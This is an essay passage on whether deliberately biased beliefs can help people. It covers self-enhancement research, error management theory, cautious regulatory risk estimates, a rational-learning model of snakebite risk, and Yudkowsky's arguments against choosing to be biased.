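The epidemiologist also hoped that believing in a 40% chance would help her recruit. Dufner and colleagues found that how other people see self-enhancers depends on how well they know them. Among strangers, self-enhancement went with a slightly better overall impression (a correlation of 0.11 in 22 studies). Among people who had met the self-enhancer before, the correlation was −0.04 in 30 studies, too small to distinguish from zero.

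The link is stronger for leadership, at least among strangers. People who overrated their own competence and drive impressed strangers as assertive and dominant, with a correlation of 0.25 in 11 studies. In seven studies of people who already knew each other, the correlation was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance. People who overrated themselves in this way also struck others as slightly less warm and trustworthy (−0.10 in 24 studies). Overrating herself might therefore help the epidemiologist at a first meeting. But she needs her recruits to stay for ten years, and it would help less once they had worked beside her for a year.

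Julia Galef, who co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning, doubts that leaders need even this much self-deception. In Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), a podcast interview about her book *The Scout Mindset*, she says that people confuse two kinds of confidence. Social confidence is a self-assured manner, including firm speech, good posture and taking charge. Epistemic confidence is how certain someone is that a claim is true. As Galef reads the research, people follow leaders who have social confidence, and epistemic confidence hardly matters.

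Her main example is Jeff Bezos. When he was raising money for Amazon, he told investors that it had about a 70% chance of failing, and that they shouldn't invest unless they could afford to lose everything. Those who invested anyway remembered his passion, his energy and his knowledge of the market. When interviewers asked whether he was sure of success, he said nobody could be, but that he was confident the company was doing everything it could. He could say this firmly because he believed it.

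Bezos got his 30% by estimating that about 10% of internet startups succeed and adjusting upwards for his own talent and the quality of his idea. That adjustment may have been one of Taylor and Brown's illusions, since people often misjudge how they compare with their peers. We can't tell from Amazon's success whether 30% was too high, because a startup with a 10% chance could also have succeeded.

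Galef also mentions Elon Musk, who gave his rocket company SpaceX about a 10% chance of succeeding. Scott Alexander, reviewing her book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, added the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who had put his own chances of success at 20% to 25%. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed the year after the review. These founders show that a person can start and run an enormous company without feeling certain that it will succeed, but Galef and Alexander picked them from among famous people, so they can't show how much certainty helps on average. Measuring that would also require counting the founders who gave investors honest odds and raised no money. Galef's interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, recalled a venture capitalist who told him that founders have to believe completely in their companies.

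The epidemiologist also wants to keep her 40% estimate to help her through bad years. Galef answers that a long shot can be worth taking if success would be valuable enough and failure would be bearable. She concedes that expected value helps people when they are deciding whether to take a risk or looking back on their choices, but that their daily motivation comes from nearer goals, such as a product they plan to ship that week. So the epidemiologist could take on the project with a 10% chance of success because of the lives it might save, and keep going because another hospital is about to start sending its data.

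Galef takes a similar view of false comfort. The psychologists Carol Tavris and Elliot Aronson wrote that people need some self-justification to avoid torturing themselves with regret. Galef replies that people could instead admit the mistake and take comfort in having learned from it. Alexander thinks her book at times "sounds a little facile" on this subject, and Galef doesn't claim that honest comfort is always available. Someone who has tried to find honest comfort and still can't function is not obviously wrong to want false comfort.

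Most studies in the meta-analysis measured how highly people think of their own qualities, which is neither of Galef's two kinds of confidence. Researchers asked about narcissism, saintly habits, or how people compare with their peers. Checking self-ratings against intelligence tests does detect a factual error, but the error is about an ability the person already has. Some comparisons measured whether people were more hopeful about their own future than about other people's, which is closer to an estimate of odds.

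A scientist could score high on almost all these measures and still put her project's chances at an accurate 10%. She could also be modest about herself and overestimate the chances at 40%. Strangers' ratings depend largely on how a person comes across, which is close to what Galef means by social confidence. The evidence for a benefit is therefore strongest for a good opinion of oneself and a confident manner, and neither requires a false estimate of the odds.

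### Losses too rare to appear in a study

Studies like these would rarely detect some harms. Suppose an illusion raises a person's yearly risk of a fatal accident from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Among the 1,432 people in the studies that followed participants over time, this would cause about 0.14 extra deaths a year. Anyone who died would not fill in the second questionnaire, and the survivors might well report being slightly happier.

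Galef's founders could also live with failure. Bezos thought that at 80 he would be proud of having tried, and Musk didn't expect to be ruined if his electric car company, Tesla, failed. Greenberg compares a career to rolling dice many times, with a good chance of winning eventually, especially if the player learns something from each roll. This is good advice for people who can try again after a loss, but it doesn't apply when failure would kill them or everyone else involved.

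The official who halved every probability would probably look good in a study too. He refused to pay 10 for a precaution against a 1.55% chance of losing 1,000. More than 98% of the time, there is no disaster and he ends up 10 better off than an accurate official who paid. If a psychologist followed 50 such officials, each facing a separate hazard, there would be a 46% chance that none of them suffered a disaster. She would then find that optimism had saved each of them 10, although each had accepted an expected loss of 15.5 to save it. If a disaster did happen but harmed the public rather than the official, a questionnaire about his own happiness might not detect it.

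## Should beliefs lean toward the worse outcome when errors cost unequal amounts?

Suppose the optimistic official's successor, anxious to avoid his mistake, doubles every probability instead of halving it. She will sometimes pay for unnecessary precautions but will rarely face a disaster unprepared. If a missed disaster does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, her bias seems better than his.

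Manufacturers make smoke alarms so sensitive that burnt toast can set them off, because an alarm can't reliably tell toast from a house fire, and the only way to catch every fire is to accept false alarms. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) apply the same principle to problems such as how strong an earthquake a nuclear plant should withstand. They argue that a bias toward the less harmful mistake can be an effective strategy when the odds are uncertain and one mistake is more harmful than the other.

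The epidemiologist's colleague could defend his 30% this way, because a country that prepares needlessly for a pandemic loses much less than one that fails to prepare.

### Error management theory

The general form of this argument is error management theory, from evolutionary psychology. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) explain that if one kind of mistake consistently harmed our ancestors more than its opposite, natural selection should have favoured minds that lean toward the less harmful one. They imagine an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass, where sticks are nine times as common as snakes. The animal wastes 1 unit of energy if it moves away from a stick, but may lose as many as 50 if it stays near a snake.

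The animal has to decide how much evidence to require. Haselton and Nettle measure evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting this glimpse from a snake divided by the probability of getting it from a stick. With each cost measured against the right choice, the best rule is to treat the thing as a snake if

likelihood ratio > (chance of a stick ÷ chance of a snake) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

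Suppose an animal glimpses something that is either a snake or a stick, and sticks are nine times as common. If jumping away from a stick and ignoring a snake are equally harmful, the animal should jump only when a snake would be more than nine times as likely as a stick to produce that glimpse. If ignoring a snake is 50 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 9 × 1/50 = 0.18. The animal should then jump even at a glimpse that a stick would be five times as likely to produce, although the chance of a snake is only about 2%.

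Haselton and Nettle think many known biases fit this pattern. In experiments with loudspeakers moving on cables, the psychologist John Neuhoff and his colleagues found that people hear a sound getting louder as moving faster than a matched sound getting fainter. They also judge the approaching sound to be closer than the receding one when both are at the same distance. Getting ready too early for an approaching object wastes a moment, but getting ready too late may mean being hit by it.

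The theory predicts optimism rather than fear when missing an opportunity is worse than trying and failing, which is why Haselton and Nettle call people paranoid optimists. So someone could use the theory to defend the epidemiologist's 40% as well as her colleague's 30%.

### Changing the threshold instead of the belief

Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true." By that definition, an animal that jumps believes there is a snake, even if it considers a stick fifty times more likely. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that this fails to distinguish two kinds of bias. Someone has a behavioural bias if she makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, and a cognitive bias if her beliefs are skewed away from what the evidence supports. If one mistake is more harmful, it makes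 sense to have a behavioural bias against it, but this doesn't require a cognitive bias, because the animal can jump at every stick while knowing exactly how rare snakes are.

Their example is George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose a missed opportunity would be so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who has more than a 1% chance of being interested. If 2% of women are interested, and he knows it, he will approach all of them and get slapped 98% of the time. His beliefs are all accurate, even though his behaviour looks wildly overconfident.

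Let z be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, again measuring each against the right choice. If p is the probability of the bad outcome, and we leave out the random noise that McKay and Efferson allow for in people's choices, the rule is to act when

p > 1 / (1 + z)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 25% when a miss is three times as bad, 10% when it is nine times as bad, and 1% when it is 99 times as bad. As McKay and Efferson point out, small differences in severity account for most of the drop. The anxious official can therefore keep the accurate figure of 1.55%, without doubling it, and still pay because it is above 1%.

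This answer doesn't help someone who can't change his threshold for acting. Suppose a mayor can't bring himself to spend money on preventing a danger unless he thinks its chance is above 50%. A flood would cost his town 100, and a gate that would prevent the damage costs 1, so he should buy the gate if the chance of a flood is above 1%. He would do best to multiply the odds of a flood by 99, which turns a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) into a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1). With this bias, he makes the right decision about the gate whatever the true risk is.

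The next town downstream floods whenever the mayor's town does, and would also lose 100. A gate wouldn't work there, and a wall would cost 30, so the town should build the wall only if the chance of a flood is above 30%. Its treasurer knows this and has no trouble acting on small probabilities, but she gets her estimate of the risk from the mayor.

| True chance of a flood | Mayor's belief | Mayor's decision on the gate | Treasurer's decision on the wall |
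|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 23% | Doesn't buy (right) | Doesn't build (right) |
| 0.5% | 33% | Doesn't buy (right) | Builds, and loses 29.5 on average |
| 2% | 67% | Buys (right) | Builds, and loses 28 on average |
| 10% | 92% | Buys (right) | Builds, and loses 20 on average |
| 40% | 99% | Buys (right) | Builds (right) |

When the true chance is 0.5%, the treasurer pays 30 to avert an expected loss of 0.5. If the mayor decided about the wall himself, he would not pay in that case, because his estimate of 33% is below his high threshold of 50%. But if the true chance were 2%, he would believe it was 67% and pay 30 to avert an expected loss of 2.

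No single bias would fix both decisions, because with a threshold of 50%, the mayor needs to multiply the odds by 99 for the gate but by only about 2.3 for the wall. These multipliers are the values of z for the two decisions, so his bias builds the cost of a mistake into the probability. The treasurer then counts that cost again when she sets her threshold. An accurate estimate of 0.5% would have served them both if the mayor had been able to act on it.

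### Could evolution have favoured false beliefs anyway?

McKay and Efferson don't rule out useful false beliefs. When an object is approaching, a listener does best to estimate its arrival without bias and use that estimate to get ready a little early. But if something prevents her from estimating accurately, it is better for her to expect the object too early than too late. McKay and Efferson think error management theory needs to assume such an obstacle to accuracy, and that Haselton and Nettle left this assumption out.

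Johnson and colleagues suggest several reasons why evolution might have produced biased beliefs. Animals can't keep track of how likely and how harmful every possible error is, and a biased estimate may be faster or take less energy to produce. Natural selection may also have been unable to reach a better design, because the intermediate steps would have left animals worse off. These reasons are plausible in general, but we can't tell from them which one explains any particular bias.

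The mayor's predicament may have been common. *Evolved Bayesians will be biased*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical person who sets an unreasonably high threshold for trying to influence his tribe's policy but also overestimates his chance of success. The two faults cancel, so he speaks up exactly when he should. Natural selection would not favor correcting either one. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) make a related distinction in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, arguing that biased outcomes are never optimal but biased beliefs can be. But the overestimate cancels the high threshold only in decisions that use that threshold. If a cousin from another tribe asked this man how easily people can be persuaded, he would give her bad advice.

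Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs are biased in the way the theory predicts. In a 1982 experiment that McKay and Efferson describe, hidden observers watched conversations between a man and a woman who had just met. Male observers saw more sexual interest in the women's behavior than female observers did, although both had watched the same conversations. McKay and Efferson consider this suggestive, but add that men and women may have had different experiences before the experiment, which could justify different conclusions.

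A later experiment separated costs from beliefs more directly. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, found that when one mistake cost more than the other, people made the less costly one more often. A cue intended to trigger a supposed evolved bias toward seeing living agents behind events had no detectable effect on their choices. The cue may not have worked, and according to the paper's own model, the effects of a biased belief can be hard to detect in behavior. Still, people apparently can adjust to unequal costs without a special bias for the purpose.

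Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes that evolution also gave people an ability to bias their own beliefs, using their experience and what their culture has taught them. This version of the theory comes closest to a chosen bias. But to choose the right amount of bias, a person has to know how bad each mistake would be, and from that she can work out the right threshold for acting. The mayor couldn't have arrived at 99 without knowing that he ought to act at 1%. He has a reason to distort his belief only if he can work out the threshold but can't act on it.

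### Cautious estimates in government

Government agencies can make the mayor's mistake on a much larger scale. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) examined how American regulators estimated the risk of cancer from chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) aimed for a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk was very unlikely to exceed. Its political heads rarely saw any other estimate.

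Its analysts reached this figure by making cautious assumptions. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. They estimated the greatest risk to any individual by imagining someone who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They counted benign as well as malignant tumours in laboratory animals. They converted mouse doses to human doses using body surface area instead of weight, which made the estimated risk about 13 times as high.

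Exaggerations multiply when an analyst combines cautious assumptions, even if each might seem prudent by itself. If an analyst multiplies five independent factors together and uses twice the expected value of each, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, other researchers tried two options for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody knew enough to say which options were best, but standard procedure would have been to choose the most cautious one for each factor.

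Cautious assumptions exaggerate hazards more when less is known about them, so they can change how hazards rank, which a uniform exaggeration would not. Accurate counts of road deaths leave little room for such assumptions, whereas plausible estimates for a carcinogen can differ by a factor of 100. Regulators will therefore tend to overspend on the hazards they understand least.

In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the regulator bans B and manufacturers replace it with A, the danger doubles.

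Something like this nearly happened with petrol. In 1985 the EPA decided to cut the lead in it, and critics feared this would increase the amount of benzene, a carcinogen. The agency extrapolated its estimate for benzene from workers who had breathed more than a thousand times the usual concentration. For lead, it counted only harms documented at or near everyday levels of exposure. It estimated that the cut might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease among middle-aged men, and left out women because the study it relied on had found a significant effect only in men.

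The rule survived, partly because even the exaggerated estimate for benzene was fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations. Further analysis also suggested that cutting lead would probably reduce benzene. The example therefore shows how uneven caution could misdirect policy, though it did not do so here. Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves call it an open question whether cautious estimates raise or lower total risk. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the federal workplace safety agency disputed that risk experts are overcautious. If analysts have missed some of the ways a chemical can harm people, a high estimate may be closer to the truth than it looks.

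Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that risk aversion, the willingness to pay extra to avoid a gamble, doesn't justify overestimating the chance of a bad outcome, because it concerns how much people mind the outcome. A family may sensibly pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, though the expected loss is only $100. They don't need to believe that a fire is more likely than it is. Similarly, if people dread death from cancer more than other deaths, a regulator can give each cancer death more weight without changing its estimated probability.

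Sometimes risk aversion should not affect the choice. Suppose a worker has to handle one of two chemicals. Chemical A carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but has a 5% chance of carrying a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The worker's overall yearly risk from B is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half his risk from A. The only two outcomes are that he gets cancer or he doesn't, so he should choose B however cautious he is. An upper-bound estimate would instead make B look ten times as dangerous as A.

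One objection is that if a million people were exposed, B might cause 1,000 cancers a year, while A would cause only about 100. Some people think a thousand deaths from a single cause are worse than a thousand separate ones, and anyone worried about catastrophes may well agree. Nichols and Zeckhauser are sceptical, but they point out that even if this is right, it is a reason to count large losses more heavily. That can be done without putting the chance of those losses above 5%.

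It can also be hard to tell which direction is the cautious one. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strongest forms of that principle, which require regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He argues that they forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. A regulator who delays a new drug protects patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives far too much weight to the possible harm from approving a drug compared with the possible harm from not approving it, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. An agency that lets its estimates lean toward the worse outcome may therefore favor the outcome that would be worse for the agency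 rather than for the public.

### Should scientists take the cost of error into account?

Nichols and Zeckhauser want scientists to estimate risks and officials to decide what to do about them. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether scientists can stay out of those decisions.

Suppose a toxicologist has to say whether a dye is safe. No experiment can prove that it is, so she has to decide how much evidence is enough. It seems reasonable to demand more if the dye is for baby food than if it is for shoe polish, because a mistake would do more harm. What she accepts then depends partly on the harm an error would do. The usual standards of science already involve a similar judgement. Haselton and Nettle note that scientists generally treat announcing an effect that doesn't exist as a worse mistake than missing one that does. When the effect is liver damage, this means that calling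 a safe dye harmful counts as a worse mistake than calling a harmful dye safe.

One reply is that the toxicologist can report a 3% chance that the dye damages the liver without accepting either that it does or that it doesn't. The people who regulate baby food and shoe polish can then each apply their own threshold. The same division of labour would have saved the treasurer from building her wall.

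But the toxicologist has to make other decisions before she gets to 3%. She may have to classify a doubtful cell sample, or choose between two ways of extrapolating from high doses to low ones. If the evidence doesn't settle these questions, any choice could turn out to be harmful, and she can hardly be indifferent to that. Nichols and Zeckhauser agree that many apparently technical decisions in risk assessment are choices about values.

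Nichols and Zeckhauser's remedy is to report several estimates with a probability for each. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. An official who used the upper bound would overestimate this by a factor of about five, and one who used the likeliest figure would underestimate it by nearly half. They admit that at some steps nobody can judge these probabilities objectively, so experts would have to give their own opinions. An analyst who makes a hundred small choices can't ask experts about each one.

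I think the harm an error could do should affect how carefully the toxicologist checks a sample, but should not push her judgement toward either answer. If a wrongly classified sample could lead to thousands of poisonings, she has good reason to ask a colleague to check it, but not to count it as a tumour before the colleague answers. If she has to adopt a convention to finish the work, she can state it so that a reader making a different decision can redo the calculation.

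### The hunter who stopped crossing the grass

Someone can also end up overestimating a danger without leaning toward the worse outcome at any stage. In De Lara's *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017), a hunter returning to camp can walk through long grass, where a snake may bite him, or take a safe detour. He doesn't know how common the snakes are, and he finds out whether one was there that day only if he crosses the grass. He wants the best total result over his lifetime, with later days counting for somewhat less.

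The critical probability, above which a hunter who knew the risk would take the detour, is

(cost of detour − cost of a safe crossing) ÷ (cost of a bite − cost of a safe crossing)

Suppose a safe crossing causes no loss, the detour causes a loss of 1 and a bite causes a loss of 10. The critical probability is then 10%. If the true chance of a bite is 5%, the hunter would do best to cross every day.

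Now suppose he crosses safely four times and is bitten on the fifth. He estimates the chance of a bite at 20%. Unless he expects what he could learn from more crossings to be worth the risk, his best plan is to take the detour. He then gets no more evidence, so his estimate stays at 20% and he takes the detour for the rest of his life.

De Lara proves that a hunter who follows the best plan stops crossing only after a bite, and only when his estimate is at or above the critical probability. If the true risk is below that, a hunter who stops has overestimated it. A hunter who is lucky at first underestimates the risk, but he keeps crossing, and later bites correct his estimate. With a true risk of 5%, about 23% of hunters would be bitten at least once in their first five crossings, and some of them would never find out that they had been unlucky.

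De Lara calls this a bias that rational behaviour can produce, but the hunter isn't leaning away from the evidence, because his five crossings support an estimate of 20%. De Lara's theorem covers only places where snakes are rarer than the critical probability. Other hunters with the same results from five crossings will live where the chance of a bite is above 20%. If the hunters' starting assumptions fit the places they live in, 20% will be right on average across all those who stop at that estimate.

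The hunter would also treat new evidence differently from the mayor. Suppose a neighbour tells him that she has crossed the grass a thousand times and been bitten on fifty of them. He would be glad to hear it, lower his estimate to about 5%, and start crossing again. The mayor would have to ignore such a report, or multiply its odds by 99, because an accurate belief would stop him from buying his gate. The hunter leaves his error uncorrected because correcting it isn't worthwhile, and he gets no benefit from the error.

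De Lara suggests that the countries that gave up nuclear power after the 2011 accident in Japan may have behaved like the hunter. Unlike the hunter, though, a country that closes its reactors can still learn from other countries' reactors. De Lara's model fits best when only the people who take a risk can find out how large it is.

The snakebites in the hunter example are also painful but not deadly. If the first bite would kill the whole camp, the hunters have to use evidence from outside the grass, such as shed skins or bites in other valleys, to decide whether to cross. They may sensibly stay out from the start, but then they will never learn from experience whether the grass was safe.

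## Can an agent choose which biases to have?

Suppose engineers tell the mayor that the chance of a flood this year is 2%. He knows he ought to buy the gate, and he knows he won't unless he puts the chance above 50%. If he believed it was 67%, he would buy the gate. But he can't simply decide to believe that, and the better he remembers the engineers' figure, the harder it is to believe any other.

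In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)* (2007), Yudkowsky turns this difficulty into an argument against choosing biases at all. He is answering people who think that a wise person would decide when to be rational and when not to be, so as to be happier. The title comes from George Orwell's novel *1984*, in which an official burns a photograph in front of a prisoner and then says it never existed. What frightens the prisoner is that the official may really have forgotten it. Yudkowsky doubts that a mind could do this to itself on purpose. His argument has four premises:

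1. People don't directly control their beliefs. Nobody can make herself believe that the sky is green by an act of will.
2. To choose a bias rationally, a person has to know what it will cost her, and for that she first needs an accurate view of the matter.
3. Once she has the accurate view, she can't get rid of it. She would have to forget it, and then forget that she had forgotten it.
4. If she chooses the bias without the accurate view, she chooses blindly, which isn't rational either.

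If all four are true, nobody can rationally choose a bias, because the knowledge needed to choose well would prevent the person from being deceived.

### Changing a belief indirectly

Doxastic voluntarism is the view that people can control their beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* distinguishes direct control from indirect control, such as doing research and weighing the results. Philosophers agree that people have indirect control over some of their beliefs, but disagree about direct control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism*, some who deny direct control think the concept of belief rules it out, while others think human psychology just happens to prevent it. If the limit is only psychological, some people may have more control than others.

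Indirect control is enough for the epidemiologist. Pascal told his unbeliever to go to mass and let belief follow. She could similarly share an office with optimists, give her recruiting talk three times a week, read only about projects that succeeded, and keep skipping lunch with her colleague. After a year, she might sincerely say 40%.

She would have trouble controlling how strong the bias became, though. Her habits and the people around her can shift a belief, but she can't make them stop at 40%. She might get stuck at 15%, which would skew her advice without making her a better recruiter, or end up at 80% and refuse to close a project that was clearly failing. The mayor has even less room for error, since any belief below 50% leaves his town without a gate.

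She might also succeed only in part. Yudkowsky warns that people who try to deceive themselves may come to believe that they believe something without actually believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives an example that some philosophers interpret this way. Ellen says she is doing well in her biology class, but she never looks at her test results, and she feels dread when her teacher sends her an email headed "your class performance". On this reading, Ellen says what she thinks she believes but acts on what she really believes. If the epidemiologist ended up like Ellen, she could tell recruits 40% with complete sincerity, and perhaps that is all she needs from the belief. The same result would not help the mayor, who needs a belief that gets him to spend money.

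Two years after the first essay, Yudkowsky admitted in *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive* (2009) that he had meant his remark about the green sky partly as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone who keeps telling herself "I can't fool myself" will remember the phrase when she is tempted to try, which makes her less likely to succeed. A reader called Hal objected that people who really can't fool themselves don't need the phrase, and that for everyone else it is a lie. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky recommends saying it only if saying it makes it true. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that the person must already have enough potential for the belief to come true. The speaker would then be like James's climber, who can be 90% confident without bias because his confidence steadies his legs.

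This is a reasonable defence of the phrase, but it weakens the premise. If people have to talk themselves into being unable to believe at will, some of them could presumably do something close to it before. Hanson argued in the same discussion that actions can be more or less deliberate, so even if Yudkowsky can't deceive himself in the most deliberate way, that hardly restricts him in practice. Yudkowsky answered that once someone wonders whether a self-deception is deliberate, it already is. That may stop someone who asks the question, but the epidemiologist can miss lunch for years without asking it.

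### Self-deception without forgetting

A dealer who sells a faulty car as sound can deceive the buyer because he knows about the fault and she doesn't. To deceive himself in the same way, he would have to believe both that the car was sound and that it was faulty, and he would have to fall for a trick while he was playing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these two puzzles have led a few philosophers to doubt that self-deception is possible. Yudkowsky's premise about forgetting comes from the same difficulty.

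Some philosophers reply that people can deceive themselves over time. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an official who has broken the law destroys the records and writes false entries in her diary, knowing she will probably forget having done so. When investigators question her a year later, she consults the diary and sincerely believes she is innocent. She had to forget what she did, but this took no special power because memories fade anyway.

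In another example, an atheist sets out to believe in God because it seems the best bet. She succeeds and remembers the whole plan, but she thinks that, by God's grace, even this misguided path led her to the truth. The epidemiologist might likewise remember that she once set out to believe 40%, and conclude that along the way she had learned how good her team was. So a person doesn't always have to forget the accurate view, because she can come to regard it as a mistake.

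Critics say that cases like these are unusual. Much self-deception seems to happen immediately, as when a philosopher reads a rejection letter full of accurate criticisms and goes on thinking that her article is excellent. This is a fair objection to a general theory of self-deception, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's premise that a person can't lose an accurate view she has already formed. The official and the atheist both manage to lose one, though slowly.

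The philosopher Alfred Mele explains ordinary self-deception without assuming any intention to deceive. Suppose Allison's daughter is struggling at school, and most of the evidence points to a learning difficulty. Allison badly wants this to be false. That wish leads her to misread the evidence and conclude that her daughter is fine. She may never have believed the truth, so she need not have made herself forget it.

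Mele also has to explain why wishes bias some beliefs but not others. He argues that people demand more evidence for a conclusion when they would lose more by wrongly accepting it. Josh loves a particular chocolate and doesn't want it to come from exploited farmers. If he wrongly decided that it did, he would give up his favourite treat for nothing, so he demands strong evidence. But if he worked for a fair-trade campaign group, he would lose credibility by eating chocolate that came from exploited farmers. He would then take the evidence more seriously, even though his wish that the farmers weren't exploited would be just as strong. Critics reply that people sometimes have all these motives and still don't deceive themselves, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

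Allison's case is weak support for the idea that people can choose their biases. She became biased without noticing, while she thought she was looking for the truth. If she had first worked out that a false belief about her daughter would make her happier, she would have known what she was doing when she explained away a teacher's report. Josh's case is more useful to someone who wants to choose a bias, because he can change jobs. A person can make herself more or less prone to a bias by changing the consequences of a mistake, without deciding what to believe. For example, the epidemiologist could publish her forecasts under her own name if she wanted to be accurate, or make sure that nobody compared them with the results if she wanted to stay hopeful.

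People can also deceive themselves into beliefs they dislike, which is what her colleague would be doing if he raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic from 3% to 30%. The encyclopedia's example is someone who worries about fire and comes to believe, on little evidence, that she has left the stove on. She goes home to check, so the belief keeps the house safe. The philosopher Dana Nelkin suggests that such a person wants to believe the stove is on without wanting it to be on. The colleague feels the same way about the pandemic, except that he knows he wants the belief.

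Someone who only keeps a bias she already has has no accurate view to forget. The philosopher Richard Holton describes someone who readily admits that she ignores certain facts because they would undermine a belief she cherishes. He calls her wilfully ignorant rather than self-deceived, since she makes no mistake about herself. This fits the epidemiologist if she only avoids the lunch, but then she is choosing without knowing what she will lose.

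### Knowing what a bias will cost

How much an agent needs to know before choosing a bias depends on the bias. An amateur runner who believes he will finish a marathon in under four hours doesn't need an accurate estimate of his time to see how the illusion could hurt him. If he is healthy and has no money at stake, he risks only a disappointing afternoon, whether his true time would be four and a quarter hours or five.

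A person can also learn about a bias from other people's experience. Suppose researchers follow 10,000 people who are too optimistic about their work and find that 9,990 of them gain 10 each and the other 10 lose 5,000 each. The average gain is just under 5. Someone who reads this can judge that optimism is a good bet before she knows anything about her own prospects. This refutes the claim that she must debias herself before she can know anything about the consequences of a bias.

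But suppose all ten of the losers were among 1,000 people who worked with dangerous machinery. People in that group lost an average of about 40 each through optimism, while everyone else gained 10. A reader who works with such machinery would be badly mistaken to rely on the overall average, and she may not be able to find out from the published figures who the losers were. A small study might also miss the losers, just as a study of optimistic officials could miss the disasters.

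Yudkowsky thinks people are especially bad at allowing for losses of this kind. When they consider a risky choice, they search their memory for dangers. If they find none, they conclude that the choice is safe, when they may just not know the dangers. This is a good reason to demand a larger expected benefit before adopting a bias, but it doesn't show that every choice made without an accurate view is uninformed. Patients agree to operations because of how earlier patients fared, although they can't know how their own bodies will react, and people don't generally consider them irrational for it.

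### The driver without a seat belt

Yudkowsky's example is a driver who overrates his skill, feels safe, and doesn't bother with a seat belt. Suppose the comfort of this belief is worth 1 unit a day to him, and that he would lose 10,000 units in a crash without the belt and nothing in a crash with it. The true chance of a crash is 1 in 5,000 each day, but he puts it at 1 in 20,000. He admits he is an optimist and asks whether his optimism does him more good than harm.

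| Estimate used | Daily chance of a crash | Expected loss per day | Comfort per day | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figure | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Driver's own figure | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

His belief makes him worse off by 1 a day. But he has only his own estimate, which is that the belief makes him better off by 0.5, so he approves of it. Although his arithmetic is correct, one of his inputs comes from the bias he is trying to judge.

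We can work out how often this will happen. Let p be the true daily chance of a crash, L the loss and B the daily benefit of the belief. The belief is worth having if p × L is less than B, or in other words if

p < B / L

A driver who divides every chance by k will think it is worth having if

p < k × (B / L)

Here B/L is 1 in 10,000 and k is 4. The driver will therefore wrongly approve of his optimism if the true chance is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,500. If he divided chances by ten instead of four, he would approve at any chance up to 1 in 1,000. The stronger his bias, the more dangerous his driving can be before he objects to that bias.

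He won't quickly learn from experience that he is overconfident. At the true rate, he has a 93% chance of getting through a year without a crash, compared with 98% if he were as good as he thinks. A safe year should therefore make him slightly more confident. Even at the true rate, he has a 48% chance of going ten years without a crash.

Statistics about other people should help him, but only if he applies them to himself. Suppose an insurer tells him that drivers with his age and mileage crash once in 5,000 days. If he accepts that figure as his own risk, he corrects his bias. But he thinks he drives better than they do, so he may divide the risk by four and return to his estimate of 1 in 20,000.

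A car that won't start until he fastens his belt would serve him better than either his bias or the truth. He could keep believing he is a wonderful driver, enjoy the 1 a day, and lose nothing in a crash. But he would first have to accept such a car, and by his own figures he hardly needs it.

The runner's illusion doesn't corrupt his judgement in this way, because being wrong about his finishing time has little effect on how harmful he thinks being wrong would be. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against biases about risk, or about one's own competence, than against biases in general. But the epidemiologist and her colleague want biases about exactly these things. If the foundation funds her system instead of the better rival because of her 40% figure, she will count that mistake as a benefit of her optimism. If he believes that a pandemic has a 30% chance, he will think each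 hour of preparation does ten times as much good as it does, and he will overvalue the belief that keeps him preparing by the same factor.

One could object that everyone is in the driver's position. *Pascalian Meditations*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubts that there is any "Archimedean point" from which people could be objective if they had the will. On this view, a person trying to remove her biases judges them with the same faulty mind as a person trying to pick the useful ones. Cowen thinks enough ego to get the work done may do more for society than an excessive attachment to truth-seeking.

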